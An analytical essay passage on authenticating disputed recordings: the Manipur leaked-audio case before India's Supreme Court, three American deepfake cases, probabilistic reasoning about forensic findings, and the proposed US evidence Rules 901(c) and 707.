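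The university also reported that its comparison recordings of Singh, which came from India's state broadcaster, Doordarshan, were modified. Nobody claims that Doordarshan faked these recordings, so the examiners probably detected traces of ordinary broadcast processing. A test that labels both a leaked clip and a state broadcast "modified" gives no reason to think that the leaked clip is fake. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of India asked whether the university stood by this finding.

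The judges also asked why the university could not compare the voice in the untampered portions. That would be reasonable if the alterations were cuts, which remove or reorder speech but leave the remaining voice unchanged. Software can compare voices from about a minute of clear speech. Bhati answered that examiners could not reliably identify any untampered portions. She said the university had found variations throughout the file, and that "signal alterations" had damaged the features an examiner measures, as Yadav reported. Filtering, noise reduction and repeated compression can do this because they change the sound of every word.

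Caution is reasonable when a file has gone through such processing, but an altered file may still be fit for comparison. Examiners can test this by measuring how often comparisons go wrong. They could process known recordings of Singh and of other Meitei men in the way the leaked file appears to have been processed, then check whether their software could still tell the men apart. If it could, the leaked file would be fit for comparison. No public account of the university's work mentions such a test. Examiners who reject every altered file without one will reject almost every leaked recording.

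The July finding damages the trust more than the earlier ones because the long recording was supposed to be untouched, whereas the trust's lawyer had already admitted cuts in the 48-minute version. The alterations could have an innocent explanation, such as a recording app that paused or suppressed noise, or a pen drive that did not hold the first copy, but a forgery would also show them. In April, Bhushan described the original as 54 minutes long, but three weeks later he offered 146 minutes. He may have meant only the relevant part of the meeting the first time, but the court has reason to ask about the difference.

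If the 41 alterations are cuts, they would be about three and a half minutes apart on average, leaving plenty of speech for a voice comparison. Neither report of the hearing names the scientist who gave Bhati the figure or says whether the alterations were cuts or changes in processing.

Even when a voice is genuine, editing can change the meaning of what was said. Deleting a question, for example, can make "yes" the answer to a different one. Bhushan says that the context remains clear in the 48-minute version. Examiners could check this by lining it up with the long recording. If only the whistleblower's speech is missing from the short version, his account of the editing is probably true. If some of Singh's speech is missing too, someone removed more than the whistleblower's voice. This comparison does not require identifying the speakers, but neither side has reported making it.

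Bhati nevertheless told the judges the clips were "clearly manipulated" and asked them to dismiss the petition with costs. The Hitavada wrote that the university had "virtually given a clean chit", meaning it had cleared Singh. Both statements go further than the reports. The university had said it could not tell whether the voice was his.

### What 93% could mean

Truth Labs' figure has the opposite problem, because it looks like an answer to the judges' question about the voice. According to The Wire, the firm reported both a "93% match" and a "high probability" that the voices were the same. A match and a probability are different things, and the figure could mean at least three:

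1. **A probability that Singh was speaking.** If the examiners started from even odds, 93% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 13. If they had started with 20 men who were equally likely to be the speaker, the same ratio would give only 41%.
2. **A similarity score.** This needs a reference population, a set of other speakers who show how common such a score is. Suppose 70% of pairs of recordings by the same man score 93 or more. If only 1% of pairs by different Meitei men do, the ratio is 70. If 20% do, it is 3.5.
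3. **A share of features that agreed.** Like the percentages on the American voiceprint examiners' seven-level scale, this would not be a probability at all.

Neither Bhushan's remarks in court nor press accounts of the trust's evidence specify which of these Truth Labs meant, or include a reference population or an error rate. The Wire reports that Truth Labs' known samples came from YouTube and other sources, so the firm was comparing compressed public speeches with a phone recording of a meeting. That difference could lower the score of a genuine match, but nobody can tell by how much without tests on similar pairs.

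It is also unclear who should be in the reference population. The speaker on the recording quotes Shah addressing him as "Biren ji", so if he is not Singh, he is probably an impersonator or a voice clone rather than another politician whose voice happens to resemble Singh's. An ordinary reference population underestimates how well an imitated or cloned voice would match Singh's.

Truth Labs' finding that the recording was unedited is a further reason for doubt. By Bhushan's own account, the whistleblower had cut about five minutes. If Truth Labs examined that version, it missed edits that everyone now accepts were there, though it may have meant only that it found no breaks in the passages it compared. A missed cut would not make the firm's voice comparison wrong, but the "unedited" finding needs explaining before a court relies on that comparison.

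### Did anyone test for a synthetic voice?

The court asked only about tampering and speaker comparison, not synthesis detection. The trust's list of Truth Labs' tests does not include synthesis detection either.

Accounts of what the university found on this point conflict. Yadav reported in April 2026 that it had found editing but "no deepfake or AI-based editing". The trust wrote in its affidavit of November 2025 that the university had declared the clips "tampered" or "AI-generated". The two accounts may describe different reports, or the university may use one category for both editing and AI generation. Neither account names a detector or gives its error rate. The university may have looked for synthesis, but its reports are sealed, so no one outside the case can judge how well it did so.

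Other Indian judges have been quicker to send claims of voice cloning to a laboratory. In October 2026, the Delhi High Court ordered a central laboratory to examine a disputed phone recording after a man said it could be an AI clone of his voice, according to Webindia123's *Delhi HC orders CBIs CFSL to examine disputed audio in BPTP case* (2026).

The Manipur recording is 48 minutes long, much longer than the 26-second clip from Tamil Nadu on which three teams of examiners disagreed. Faking all of it with 2024 software would have taken a great deal of work, which makes a complete fabrication less likely. Someone could still have inserted a few synthetic sentences into a genuine conversation.

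### A government laboratory

When the judges read out the October report, Bhushan cited Truth Labs and its record. Justice Sanjay Kumar replied that the university "is supposed to be the premier forensic lab". Bhushan answered, "Yes, but it is a government lab."

His objection has some force. The BJP, Singh's party, governs India, and the national government has asked the court to dismiss the petition. The police who chose the clips worked for the state Singh had led until that February. An honest laboratory can still reach a useless result if an interested party decides what it receives. But Bhushan had no evidence that the university's examiners had slanted their findings, and his own laboratory was working from material his client had supplied.

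The judge's reply relied on reputation, which is a poor substitute for an error rate. By April 2026 the judges were asking why no central laboratory could reach a conclusion. Kumar also mocked the university for writing "pandrive" several times. Bhati later explained that the examiners had copied the label as they received it, as careful examiners should.

A better way to settle the argument would be to give both laboratories the same blind test, using recordings as poor as the disputed file, and see which made fewer mistakes. Bhushan said in August that he would show the July report to Truth Labs, LiveLaw reported, so it will probably get one critical reading. But the confidentiality order prevents other scientists from reviewing it. The judges may want to protect the whistleblower, whose voice is on the long recording. The court could still publish where a file was altered and how the examiners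 knew, since that would not usually reveal who he is.

### How much proof an investigation needs

The trust is asking the court for an investigation, not a finding that Singh is guilty. It argues in its affidavit that an inconclusive forensic report is no reason to prevent an investigation, since investigators can close the case if they find nothing.

A low threshold makes sense for opening an investigation because leaving a real crime uninvestigated is worse than investigating and finding nothing. If it is nine times as bad, investigating is the better choice once the probability of a crime passes 10%. In a criminal trial, convicting an innocent person is the worse error, so conviction often requires a probability of guilt above 95%.

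The table below uses invented but plausible numbers and starts from even odds that the recording is of Singh speaking his own words. Each row gives Truth Labs' result a different weight. The lowest is no weight, because a good voice clone would match too, and the highest is the most generous reading of 93%. The last column assumes that alterations like those in the long recording are four times as common in fakes as in genuine leaks.

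| Likelihood ratio of the voice match | Alterations equally common in fakes and genuine leaks | Alterations four times as common in fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3.5 | 78% | 47% |
| 13 | 93% | 76% |

Every result is high enough to justify an investigation but too low to justify a conviction. Starting from a probability of 10% instead of 50% would put some of the results below the threshold for investigating, so the starting probability matters. It depends on evidence outside the audio, such as whether the meeting took place.

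The government replies that the trust should have gone first to the High Court in Manipur, and that the state is now peaceful and the court should not "meddle" with that. If the peace is as fragile as this implies, a mistaken investigation would put it at risk as well as waste staff time, so the threshold for ordering one should be higher. A very low threshold would also let anyone with editing software start an inquiry into an opponent. The court's November 2024 order reasonably guarded against that by requiring the trust to produce some evidence first. Because the trust wants an unusual investigation supervised by the Supreme Court itself, the judges can fairly require more evidence than the police would need to open a case.

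But the judges have asked for much more. A "clear finding" that the same person is speaking in every clip is close to what a prosecutor would have to prove at trial, and the judges have spent almost two years seeking it from laboratories that had good reasons not to give it. The delay also weakens the evidence, because witnesses forget and phones are lost.

Justice Vinod Chandran asked what evidentiary value a secret recording of a private meeting could have. That question matters more for a trial than for an investigation. Even if no court admitted the recording, investigators could use it to decide whom to question. They could establish when the meeting took place and who attended, ask the other Meitei leaders what Singh said, and check police records for the use of bombs after Shah's visit. They could also take a fresh voice sample from Singh, which the judges raised in April 2026 but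 did not order.

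## Three American courts decide whether something was fabricated

The Manipur petitioners want an investigation because police can ask who recorded a conversation and who was in the room, while a laboratory can examine only the file. American police and judges could ask such questions in three cases about alleged deepfakes that ended in 2025 and 2026. In Maryland, a man accused of faking a school principal's voice took a plea. In California, a judge dismissed a lawsuit because the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake videos. In New Hampshire, a jury acquitted a man accused of altering a police officer's voice. Only the California case ended with a judge's written finding of fabrication.

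### A principal's voice in Maryland

On 16 January 2024 a 46-second recording appeared on Instagram. In it, a voice like that of Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, disparaged Black students and teachers. Eiswert denied making the remarks. The school district removed him from the school while it investigated, and he and his family received threats.

Baltimore County police consulted two forensic specialists and described their findings in charging documents. An analyst who worked under contract for the FBI found traces of AI-generated content that a person had later edited, adding background noise for realism. Hany Farid, who would examine the Vance clip a year later, found that someone had manipulated the recording and spliced several recordings together.

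The lawyers Loring and Ryan (2025) write in *Synthetic Media Creates New Authenticity Concerns for Legal Evidence* that it took two forensic analysts to determine what the recording was. But only the first analyst found AI. Farid's finding concerns editing, and it would fit either a forger who joined sentences from a cloned voice or one who cut up genuine speech.

Rahul Sood, chief product officer of Pindrop, a company that sells detection software, published a third analysis. He complained that other detection companies had declared the recording a deepfake with little explanation, and described Pindrop's own tests:

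1. **Synthesis detection.** The software divided the recording into 11 segments of four seconds. It scored eight as live speech and three as indeterminate. The overall score was 20 on a scale where 100 means almost certainly synthetic. Sood translated this into 97% confidence that the speech was not synthetic, "based on a similar cohort". A genuine speech by the principal from 2018 scored 12, for 99% confidence.
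2. **Speaker comparison.** After reducing echo and noise, Pindrop compared the two recordings and put the likelihood of a match at about 99%.
3. **Tamper examination.** A spectrogram showed six moments of complete silence in the middle of noisy speech, each about a tenth of a second long. Sood took these as signs of splicing.

He concluded that the recording was doctored but not AI-generated. All three analyses therefore found editing, and the first analyst and Pindrop disagreed about synthesis. That disagreement mattered a great deal to Eiswert. If a machine had produced the speech, he had not said it, but if someone had spliced his real speech, he might have spoken the sentences in another order or context and would have had more to explain.

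Pindrop's three sets of results are weaker evidence against synthesis than they appear. The voice match does not rule out a clone, and neither do the silences, because a forger who generated sentences one at a time could leave the same gaps when joining them. If half the recordings in Pindrop's cohort were synthetic, the detector's 97% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 32 in favour of real speech. But the FBI's contractor believed that someone had added noise to the recording, and clean results meant little in the SAFE challenge when the organisers had added noise or echo. Sood does not describe the cohort, so a reader cannot tell whether it included recordings like this one. He did ask other specialists to point out how Pindrop could be wrong, which few examiners in disputed cases do.

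The police had other evidence. Investigators used account records to link Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, to the email account that had sent the recording to members of the staff. They also found that he had searched for OpenAI tools and large language models on the school's network in the weeks before. Darien also had a motive, because Eiswert had been looking into his handling of school funds.

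The account records are good evidence that Darien sent the recording but much weaker evidence that he fabricated it, because someone who had secretly recorded his boss might also use an anonymous account. His motive could likewise explain either fabricating a recording or secretly making a real one. The searches are weaker evidence than they seem, because language models produce text, and in January 2024 OpenAI offered the public no tool for cloning a chosen person's voice. A chatbot could have written the script, but many teachers were trying chatbots that winter for ordinary reasons.

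Police arrested Darien in April 2024. A year later he entered an Alford plea to disrupting school operations, a misdemeanour, and the judge sentenced him to four months in jail. In an Alford plea, a defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt. The police account is probably right, because it explains the sender, the motive and the edits together. But the conviction did not settle whether a machine had produced the speech, because the plea meant that neither analyst had to defend a finding under cross-examination, and a person can disrupt a school with a genuine recording.

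### The California judge who looked for herself

Ariel and Maridol Mendones represented themselves in a lawsuit against the property company Cushman & Wakefield. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and filed videos in which witnesses appeared to support them. Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, would call such videos "unacknowledged" AI evidence, meaning the party offering them presents them as real. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), Judge Victoria Kolakowski of the Alameda County Superior Court suspected that generative AI had altered or created nine of their exhibits.

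Two of the suspect videos purported to show a woman named Geri Haas. EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, quotes Judge Kolakowski's observation that the woman's face lacked expression and that the picture looped. Kolakowski could compare these videos with a third, which seemed to show the same woman in a real conversation. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the judge also found that the speaker was monotone, used odd words and did not pause where a person would, and that the mouth did not match the words.

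Kolakowski then asked the plaintiffs where the videos came from. At a hearing on 12 June 2025, Maridol Mendones said that some of the people in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not reach them. On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer written questions and submit declarations. She also told them to explain why she should not end the case and refer them to county prosecutors for intentionally submitting false testimony.

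Kolakowski relied partly on one video's metadata, the information stored in the file about how and when a device recorded it. The metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. The plaintiffs had apparently suggested that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, caused the video's oddities, but she pointed out that those features required iOS 18 and a much newer phone.

Anyone can edit metadata, and the judge wrote that she was only "assuming the veracity" of it, but her argument holds either way. If the metadata was accurate, the phone could not have run the software that was supposed to explain the video. Otherwise, the plaintiffs had submitted a file with a false history and needed to explain that.

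On 9 September 2025 Kolakowski found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes. As punishment she imposed a terminating sanction, dismissing the lawsuit with prejudice so that they could not file it again. She wanted to show the public that the court had "zero tolerance" for passing off deepfakes as evidence, according to Legal Tech News' *Alameda County Judge Says Plaintiff Used AI-Generated Fake Evidence, Tosses Case* (2025).

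None of the reasons quoted from her order depends on an expert. Some were general impressions, which are unreliable given how badly people judged video in the Florida State experiment. A nervous witness reading from a script can also sound robotic and forget to pause. But the looping picture and the mouth out of step with the words were specific faults that the plaintiffs could check. A bad upload could put the sound out of step, but it would not make a face repeat its movements. Together with the missing witnesses and the failed explanation, these faults would probably have met even the clear-and-convincing standard.

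Finding that the videos were fake did not by itself prove that the plaintiffs knew it, since someone else could have deceived them. The questions about the witnesses helped to establish both whether the videos were fake and whether the plaintiffs knew. People who have filmed a witness can usually say when and where they did it, and people who received the video from someone else can say from whom.

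The case is a poor guide to how well judges detect fakes, because the ones Kolakowski caught were crude. If other litigants have submitted better fakes that no judge questioned, nobody has counted them, just as nobody counted the voiceprint examiners' undiscovered errors. Fakes made with the generators of late 2026 are less likely to loop or miss their cues, but a forger will still have to explain who the witness is and why she cannot come to court.

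### An acquittal in New Hampshire

The fraudulent use of deepfakes became a felony in New Hampshire on 1 January 2025. The first person prosecuted under the law was Jaxen Cole, a 21-year-old known on social media for motorcycle stunts. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that the video showed body-camera footage of Cole with Laconia police officer John Skehan. It begins with the officer asking why Cole had "taken off" up a hill. Then the officer's voice tells Cole that he is obviously the best at what he does and that one of his videos "had me dying laughing". Prosecutors alleged that Cole had digitally manipulated the voice and posted the result on 14 February 2025 to embarrass or harass Skehan or damage his reputation. The video's caption asked whether "this cop will be my valentine".

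The jury found Cole not guilty on both counts, according to Martin, in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*, published on 14 September 2026. A jury gives no reasons for an acquittal, and several reasons would have been possible here. The New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, the text of the law, requires the state to prove that:

- the defendant knowingly created, distributed or presented the likeness of an identifiable person
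- someone had digitally altered the person's face, body or voice so that the person appeared to say or do something they never had, or to be someone else
- the defendant's purpose was to embarrass, harass, entrap, defame or extort the person, or otherwise harm their finances or reputation.

Before the trial, Cole's lawyer, Allison Ambrose, relied on the law's exemption for satire and parody. She told The Laconia Daily Sun that the legislature had not meant the law to cover his conduct and that the constitution protected it. The prosecutor, Alexander Smeaton, called the video an attempt to "humiliate and harass" an officer for likes. A juror could have accepted that the voice was altered and still thought the video was a joke.

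Under the law's definition of a deepfake, which requires only digital alteration, the state did not have to prove that AI made the voice. But the law also exempts material that depends substantially on a human impersonator working without AI. If the defence had claimed that a friend imitated the officer's voice, prosecutors might have needed evidence of a voice generator.

The alteration should have been much easier to prove here than in the other disputes over recordings, because the police had the original footage. An examiner could compare the two versions, and a difference in the words would show an edit without any detector. The comparison alone would not prove who made the change or why.

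*New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) nonetheless presents the verdict as an example of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated. The acquittal could equally have rested on purpose or parody, so it cannot support that claim or show that the video was genuine.

Another New Hampshire jury had already acquitted Steven Kramer, a political consultant who did not dispute the fabrication. He admitted orchestrating robocalls that used a cloned voice of President Biden before the state's 2024 primary. Jurors cleared him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) identifies the court as Belknap County Superior Court,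 which also handled Cole's case.

### Is it easier to prove who made a fake?

The three cases only partly support the idea that, because detectors and examiners so often disagree, investigators should stop studying the recording and look for whoever made it.

| Case | Evidence from the recording or video | Evidence about where it came from | What the outcome settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikesville | Two findings of editing without a finding of AI, one of them denying AI; one finding of AI with later editing | Email account linked to Darien; searches for AI tools | Darien's conviction for disrupting a school |
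| Mendones | Looping picture, mismatched mouth, flat speech | Metadata; witnesses dead or out of reach | The exhibits were deepfakes |
| Cole | Body-camera footage that police could compare with the original | Posts on Cole's own accounts | The state had not proved the offence |

Records of who sent a recording are often easy to get and simple to explain to a jury, but they do not show how the sender got it. Police in Pennsylvania confused these two questions in a 2020 case, when someone using an anonymous number sent a cheerleader and her coach a video that seemed to show the girl vaping. Investigators traced the messages to Raffaela Spone, the mother of another cheerleader, and said that the video was a deepfake. According to Gizmodo, police and the girl's family spoke of the video for months as central to the case. Prosecutors later conceded that they could not prove anyone had fabricated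 the video.

Records of the fabrication itself are much stronger evidence. These include a project in a voice-cloning account that contains the disputed words, the clean speech used to train the clone, rejected versions, and a payment for the work. Suppose police suspect a man of forging a recording, but he might instead have leaked a genuine one. The invented numbers below show the difference between the two kinds of record.

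| What police find | Probability if he forged it | Probability if he leaked a genuine recording | Likelihood ratio for forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sent it from an anonymous account | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| He had searched for chatbots | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| His voice-cloning account contains the disputed words | 50% | 0.1% | 500 |
| A search finds no such account or project | 50% | 99.9% | 0.5 |

Starting from even odds, the anonymous account and the searches together raise the probability of forgery only to 75%, even if they count as independent evidence. A voice-cloning project raises it to 99.8%. With that project in evidence, the odds would still be more than 15 to one for forgery even if a detector result like Pindrop's, with a likelihood ratio of 32, favoured real speech.

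The Biden calls are the best real example. Subrahmanian's detectors had disagreed about the audio, but Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, said that Kramer had paid him to make it, and showed NBC News text messages and payment records that supported his story. Kramer's admission then removed any doubt.

Carpenter came forward, but most forgers do not. In the example, a search that finds nothing only halves the odds of forgery, because a forger can delete a project, use somebody else's account or run open-source software on a computer that police never find. Genuine recordings can lack a history too. In *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in 2026, police could not recover the device that had recorded a video of a sexual assault or establish the video's digital history. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, explains that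 the court still upheld its use at trial. The victim had recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the defence had offered no evidence that anyone had altered this particular video. The court was deciding only whether jurors could consider the video, which is a low threshold, but her testimony was stronger evidence that the video was genuine than the missing device was that it was fake.

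Investigators also need both records and forensic analysis. If they find a voice-cloning project, they still have to show that it produced the file in circulation, usually by comparing the two recordings. This is far easier than detecting synthesis in an unfamiliar file, because the examiner has both versions and can check whether the words, timing and pitch match, as with Cole's video and the body-camera footage. Forensic analysis can also guide a police search. A finding of splicing at Pikesville was a reason to look for the separate pieces, whether a machine had produced them or somebody had recorded them.

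How easy it is to prove that someone made a fake therefore depends heavily on who is investigating. Police can obtain account records, and a judge can order a litigant to explain a video or lose the case. The fact-checkers who examined the Vance clip could ask the TikTok account for a source, but they could not compel an answer or make TikTok disclose who had opened the account. Even with their powers, Maryland police needed more than three months to make an arrest, long after the recording had spread and Eiswert had left his school.

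## Draft Rule 901(c): who must prove what before a jury sees the evidence

The Iowa Supreme Court let jurors see the video in *Amyda* because they could reasonably find it genuine, and federal courts apply the same low test. Since 2023, the committee of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules of evidence has been considering a stricter test for suspected deepfakes. Under its working draft, Rule 901(c), a party who alleges a deepfake would have to offer some evidence of it, and the other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is probably genuine.

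### What the judge decides now

Rule 901(a) requires the party offering a recording (the proponent) to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the proponent says it is. This is easy for a voice. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a Virginia federal case over a settlement agreement, one side offered a recording of a phone call and the other called it a deepfake. According to the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it.

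The test is low because of how Rule 104 divides decisions between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether evidence is admissible, including whether an expert's method is reliable, and must find the necessary facts more likely than not. Rule 104(b) covers facts on which the relevance of evidence depends, and for these the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact. Courts treat authenticity this way because a threat recorded in someone else's voice is not relevant evidence against the defendant. A judge who thinks a recording is 70% likely to be fake should therefore find it authentic enough for the jury if reasonable jurors could find it genuine.

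In May 2026 the committee recommended amendments to Rule 104 for public comment. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the committee's chair, explains that the more-likely-than-not standard in Rule 104(a) comes from a 1987 Supreme Court decision and is not in the rule's text. The amendment would add the standard to the text, with the exception "unless otherwise provided in these rules". Rule 901(a) provides otherwise, so the threshold for recordings would not change.

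### What the draft would change

The May 2026 text of draft Rule 901(c) has five parts:

1. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or partly, must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication" before the court will inquire.
2. If the party does so, the court may admit the item only if the proponent shows the judge that it is "more likely than not authentic".
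3. The rule also covers items that ordinarily need no witness to authenticate them, such as newspapers.
4. The challenger must give the other parties reasonable notice before trial, unless the court orders otherwise.
5. Generative AI means a computer system that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to create synthetic content.

The challenger would thus have to meet the low standard that the proponent must meet today. If the challenge is plausible, the proponent would then have to meet a higher standard, and the court would exclude the recording if the evidence were evenly balanced.

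The draft comes with a committee note, the official commentary that courts consult when they apply a rule. The note says that a "broad claim" of deepfake is not enough, because a proponent should not have to prove every recording genuine from the start. According to the note, testimony from a witness like the one in *Burnley* would still satisfy Rule 901(a). Once the challenger has offered evidence of fabrication, though, that testimony would not ordinarily show that the recording is more likely than not authentic, because a clone may fool someone who knows the voice well. That reasoning is sound, since a good clone is made to match the voice the witness knows.

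The May text does not list the kinds of evidence that would justify an inquiry, so it is unclear whether the alleged speaker's sworn denial would be enough. Jurors may believe a single witness, so a denial could in principle support a finding of fabrication. But if a denial is enough, the first requirement would stop only people unwilling to lie under oath. If it is not, an innocent person who cannot afford an expert may never get an inquiry. The note should say which reading the committee intends.

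The draft also applies only to generative AI. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor who advised the committee, argued that the broader term "artificial intelligence" would expose ordinary footage to challenge just because someone had sharpened it with software. Her concern is reasonable, but under the narrower term, splicing of the kind found at Pikesville would not by itself trigger the draft rule. A recording that rearranged a person's real sentences would therefore be held to the lower standard.

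### A disputed voicemail

Suppose an employee sues her company and offers a 20-second voicemail in which her manager's voice threatens to fire her for complaining about unpaid overtime. The manager says that someone cloned his voice. His expert runs two detectors on the recording. Detector A, which catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine messages, flags the voicemail. Detector B, which catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 20% of genuine messages, does not.

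Detector A flagged the recording, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8 in favour of a synthetic voice. Detector B did not flag it, which gives a ratio of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the combined ratio is 4.

Under the current rule, none of this would keep the voicemail from the jury. A co-worker would testify that she recognised the manager's voice, the judge would admit the recording, and the manager's expert would present the detector results to the jurors.

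Under the draft, the judge would first ask whether a reasonable jury could find that AI had made the voicemail. A likelihood ratio of 4 would bring a juror above 50% if she initially thought there was more than a 20% chance that the voicemail was fake. Nobody has measured how often disputed voicemails are fake, so a judge could fairly accept that a reasonable juror might start above 20%, and the manager would get his inquiry.

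The employee must now persuade the judge. If the co-worker would recognise the voice in 95% of genuine voicemails and 80% of good clones, her testimony favours a genuine message by a ratio of only about 1.2. The employee also obtains phone company records showing a 20-second call from the manager's phone at the right time. A forger could borrow the phone or disguise another number as the manager's, so suppose that such a record would exist for 10% of fakes and 95% of genuine voicemails. The ratio for the record is then 9.5.

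| Judge's starting probability that the voicemail is genuine | After both detectors | After the co-worker's testimony | After the phone records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 23% | 74% |
| 80% | 50% | 54% | 92% |
| 90% | 69% | 73% | 96% |

If the employee has only her co-worker, a judge who starts at 50% must exclude the voicemail, and one who starts at 80% may narrowly admit it. The draft gives judges no guidance on where to start, so two courts could reach opposite results on identical evidence. The phone records matter more than anything else in the table, and with them all three judges would admit the recording. A voicemail usually leaves such records, but a secret recording of an in-person conversation does not, so its proponent would have to rely on the phone that made the recording or on other people who were in the room.

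If the judge admitted the voicemail, the jury could still decide that it was fake, and the manager could still call his expert. But if the manager had offered no evidence of fabrication, the draft note would support a judge who stopped his lawyer from telling jurors that anyone can fake a voice these days. The note cites *United States v. Peterson*, a 2019 federal appeals decision that upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to that case.

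### Detector scores without an expert

The manager in the example paid for an expert, but another litigant might offer only a printout from a detection website. Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, applies when an expert relies on software, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers the software's output directly or through a witness who only ran the software.

The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. When a party offers AI output without an expert, the rule would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The version in Furman's report ordinarily requires the party to bring an expert. In "exceptional circumstances" a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate. The judge should also consider whether anyone has validated the program in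 circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, whether its training data represent the people involved, and whether independent evaluators have examined it. A score from a free website would rarely meet these requirements. The best system in the SAFE challenge wrongly flagged over half of the clips from one Arabic corpus, so even a good program might not meet them if the speaker in the disputed recording used Arabic.

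The Justice Department opposed an earlier version of the rule. It argued that validation by a university or another outsider is meaningless for a forensic laboratory, because it does not test the laboratory's own instruments, staff and intended uses. The department has a point, since a program's average error rate in a contest may not predict its accuracy on one noisy phone call. That is a reason to test the program on recordings like the disputed one, but outsiders can check that test too. Nicole Owens, who directs the federal defenders in Idaho, told the committee that prosecutors increasingly introduce machine output through officers who cannot explain how the machine produced it.

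Draft Rule 707 might not apply when a party uses a detector score to obtain an inquiry. Its title limits it to evidence presented at trial, and Rule 104(a) frees judges from most evidence rules when they decide preliminary questions. A manager without an expert might therefore obtain an inquiry by submitting a detector printout that jurors could never see. A careful judge would give an unvalidated score little weight, but draft Rule 901(c) does not require this.

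### What federal judges have met

The committee wanted to know whether deepfake disputes were common enough to need a rule. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialised courts. It received 931 responses, a rate of 45%, according to its memorandum of 25 March, printed in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. Only 15 judges said that a litigant had challenged an image, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten of the 15 had seen one such challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. The district and magistrate judges among the 15 mostly reported civil cases.

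These judges handled the challenges inconsistently. Eight had required the challenger to show something before they inquired further, and nine had not (two judges who skipped the first question answered this one). Among judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% said they would require an initial showing, but they differed over how much. Of the 679 who described what they would want, 42% mentioned some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, and only 3% wanted an expert. About a third (35%) would accept a reasoned argument, which is less than the draft rule requires.

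Of the judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55% wanted to amend the rules, compared with only five of the 15 who had. Fifteen is too few to show that experience changes judges' opinions, but most of them evidently did not find the present rules unworkable.

The survey counted suspicions, so a fake that nobody questioned would not appear in it. A Texas case that one judge identified shows how a false recording can do harm before any judge considers it. In *United States v. Hernandez*, an informant pleaded guilty to obstructing justice after giving the federal government false audiovisual evidence, which had led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors had the case against that person dismissed without explaining why, and its court record contains no ruling on authenticity. The details came out in open court at the informant's sentencing on 21 January 2026. The survey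 memorandum does not say whether he used AI.

Draft Rule 901(c) would not have prevented that indictment, because the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to grand juries. It could have protected the accused at trial, but only if he had evidence of the fabrication. Investigators were better placed to find that evidence by examining the informant's phone before relying on him.

### Is the rule worth having?

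The committee is waiting mainly because few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts its proposals, had made the same point in earlier memoranda, but by April 2026 he had found enough disputes to withdraw it. Erica Yew, a California judge, told NBC News that she thought fake evidence was much more common than public reports suggest, and that she knew of no central place where courts could record it. She may be right, but without such a record nobody can tell how much more common it is.

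Capra's stronger argument is about timing. A proposal approved for public comment in spring 2026 could not have taken effect before 1 December 2028. The committee could have published the draft, watched the courts for a year and withdrawn it if no problem appeared. Instead it planned to keep a finished text in reserve. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* describes this as preparation for rapid implementation, but a finished text saves only the drafting time. The draft would still need public comment and Supreme Court approval, and Congress would then have time to block it before it took effect.

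Supporters also argue that judges would protect jurors from fakes. Delfino had earlier proposed that judges always decide authenticity, since studies were beginning to show that juries cannot detect deepfakes. Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews* reports her complaint that the committee dismissed the idea "out of hand". Capra expects judges to do better than jurors because they see more cases. The Florida State experiment gives little support for this, since legal training did not help people tell real recordings from fakes. A judge's main advantage over jurors is that she can order a party to produce the original phone or explain where a file came from. In the *Mendones* case, Judge Kolakowski caught two crude videos but wrote that she lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to settle her doubts about other exhibits. Under the draft, once there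 was evidence of fabrication, the parties who offered the exhibits would have had to do that work.

The law professor Ed Cheng thinks no new rule is necessary. He notes that jurors also overrate eyewitnesses, and that courts mostly rely on cross-examination and experts to correct them. He expects jurors to trust recordings less as fakes become common, and to look to the person who presents them. Capra replies that jurors would be fooled during a long period of adjustment, and that a general distrust of recordings would not help them tell fakes from genuine ones. Capra's argument is stronger because, if jurors discount every recording equally, other people's forgeries will weaken the case of a woman whose voicemail is genuine.

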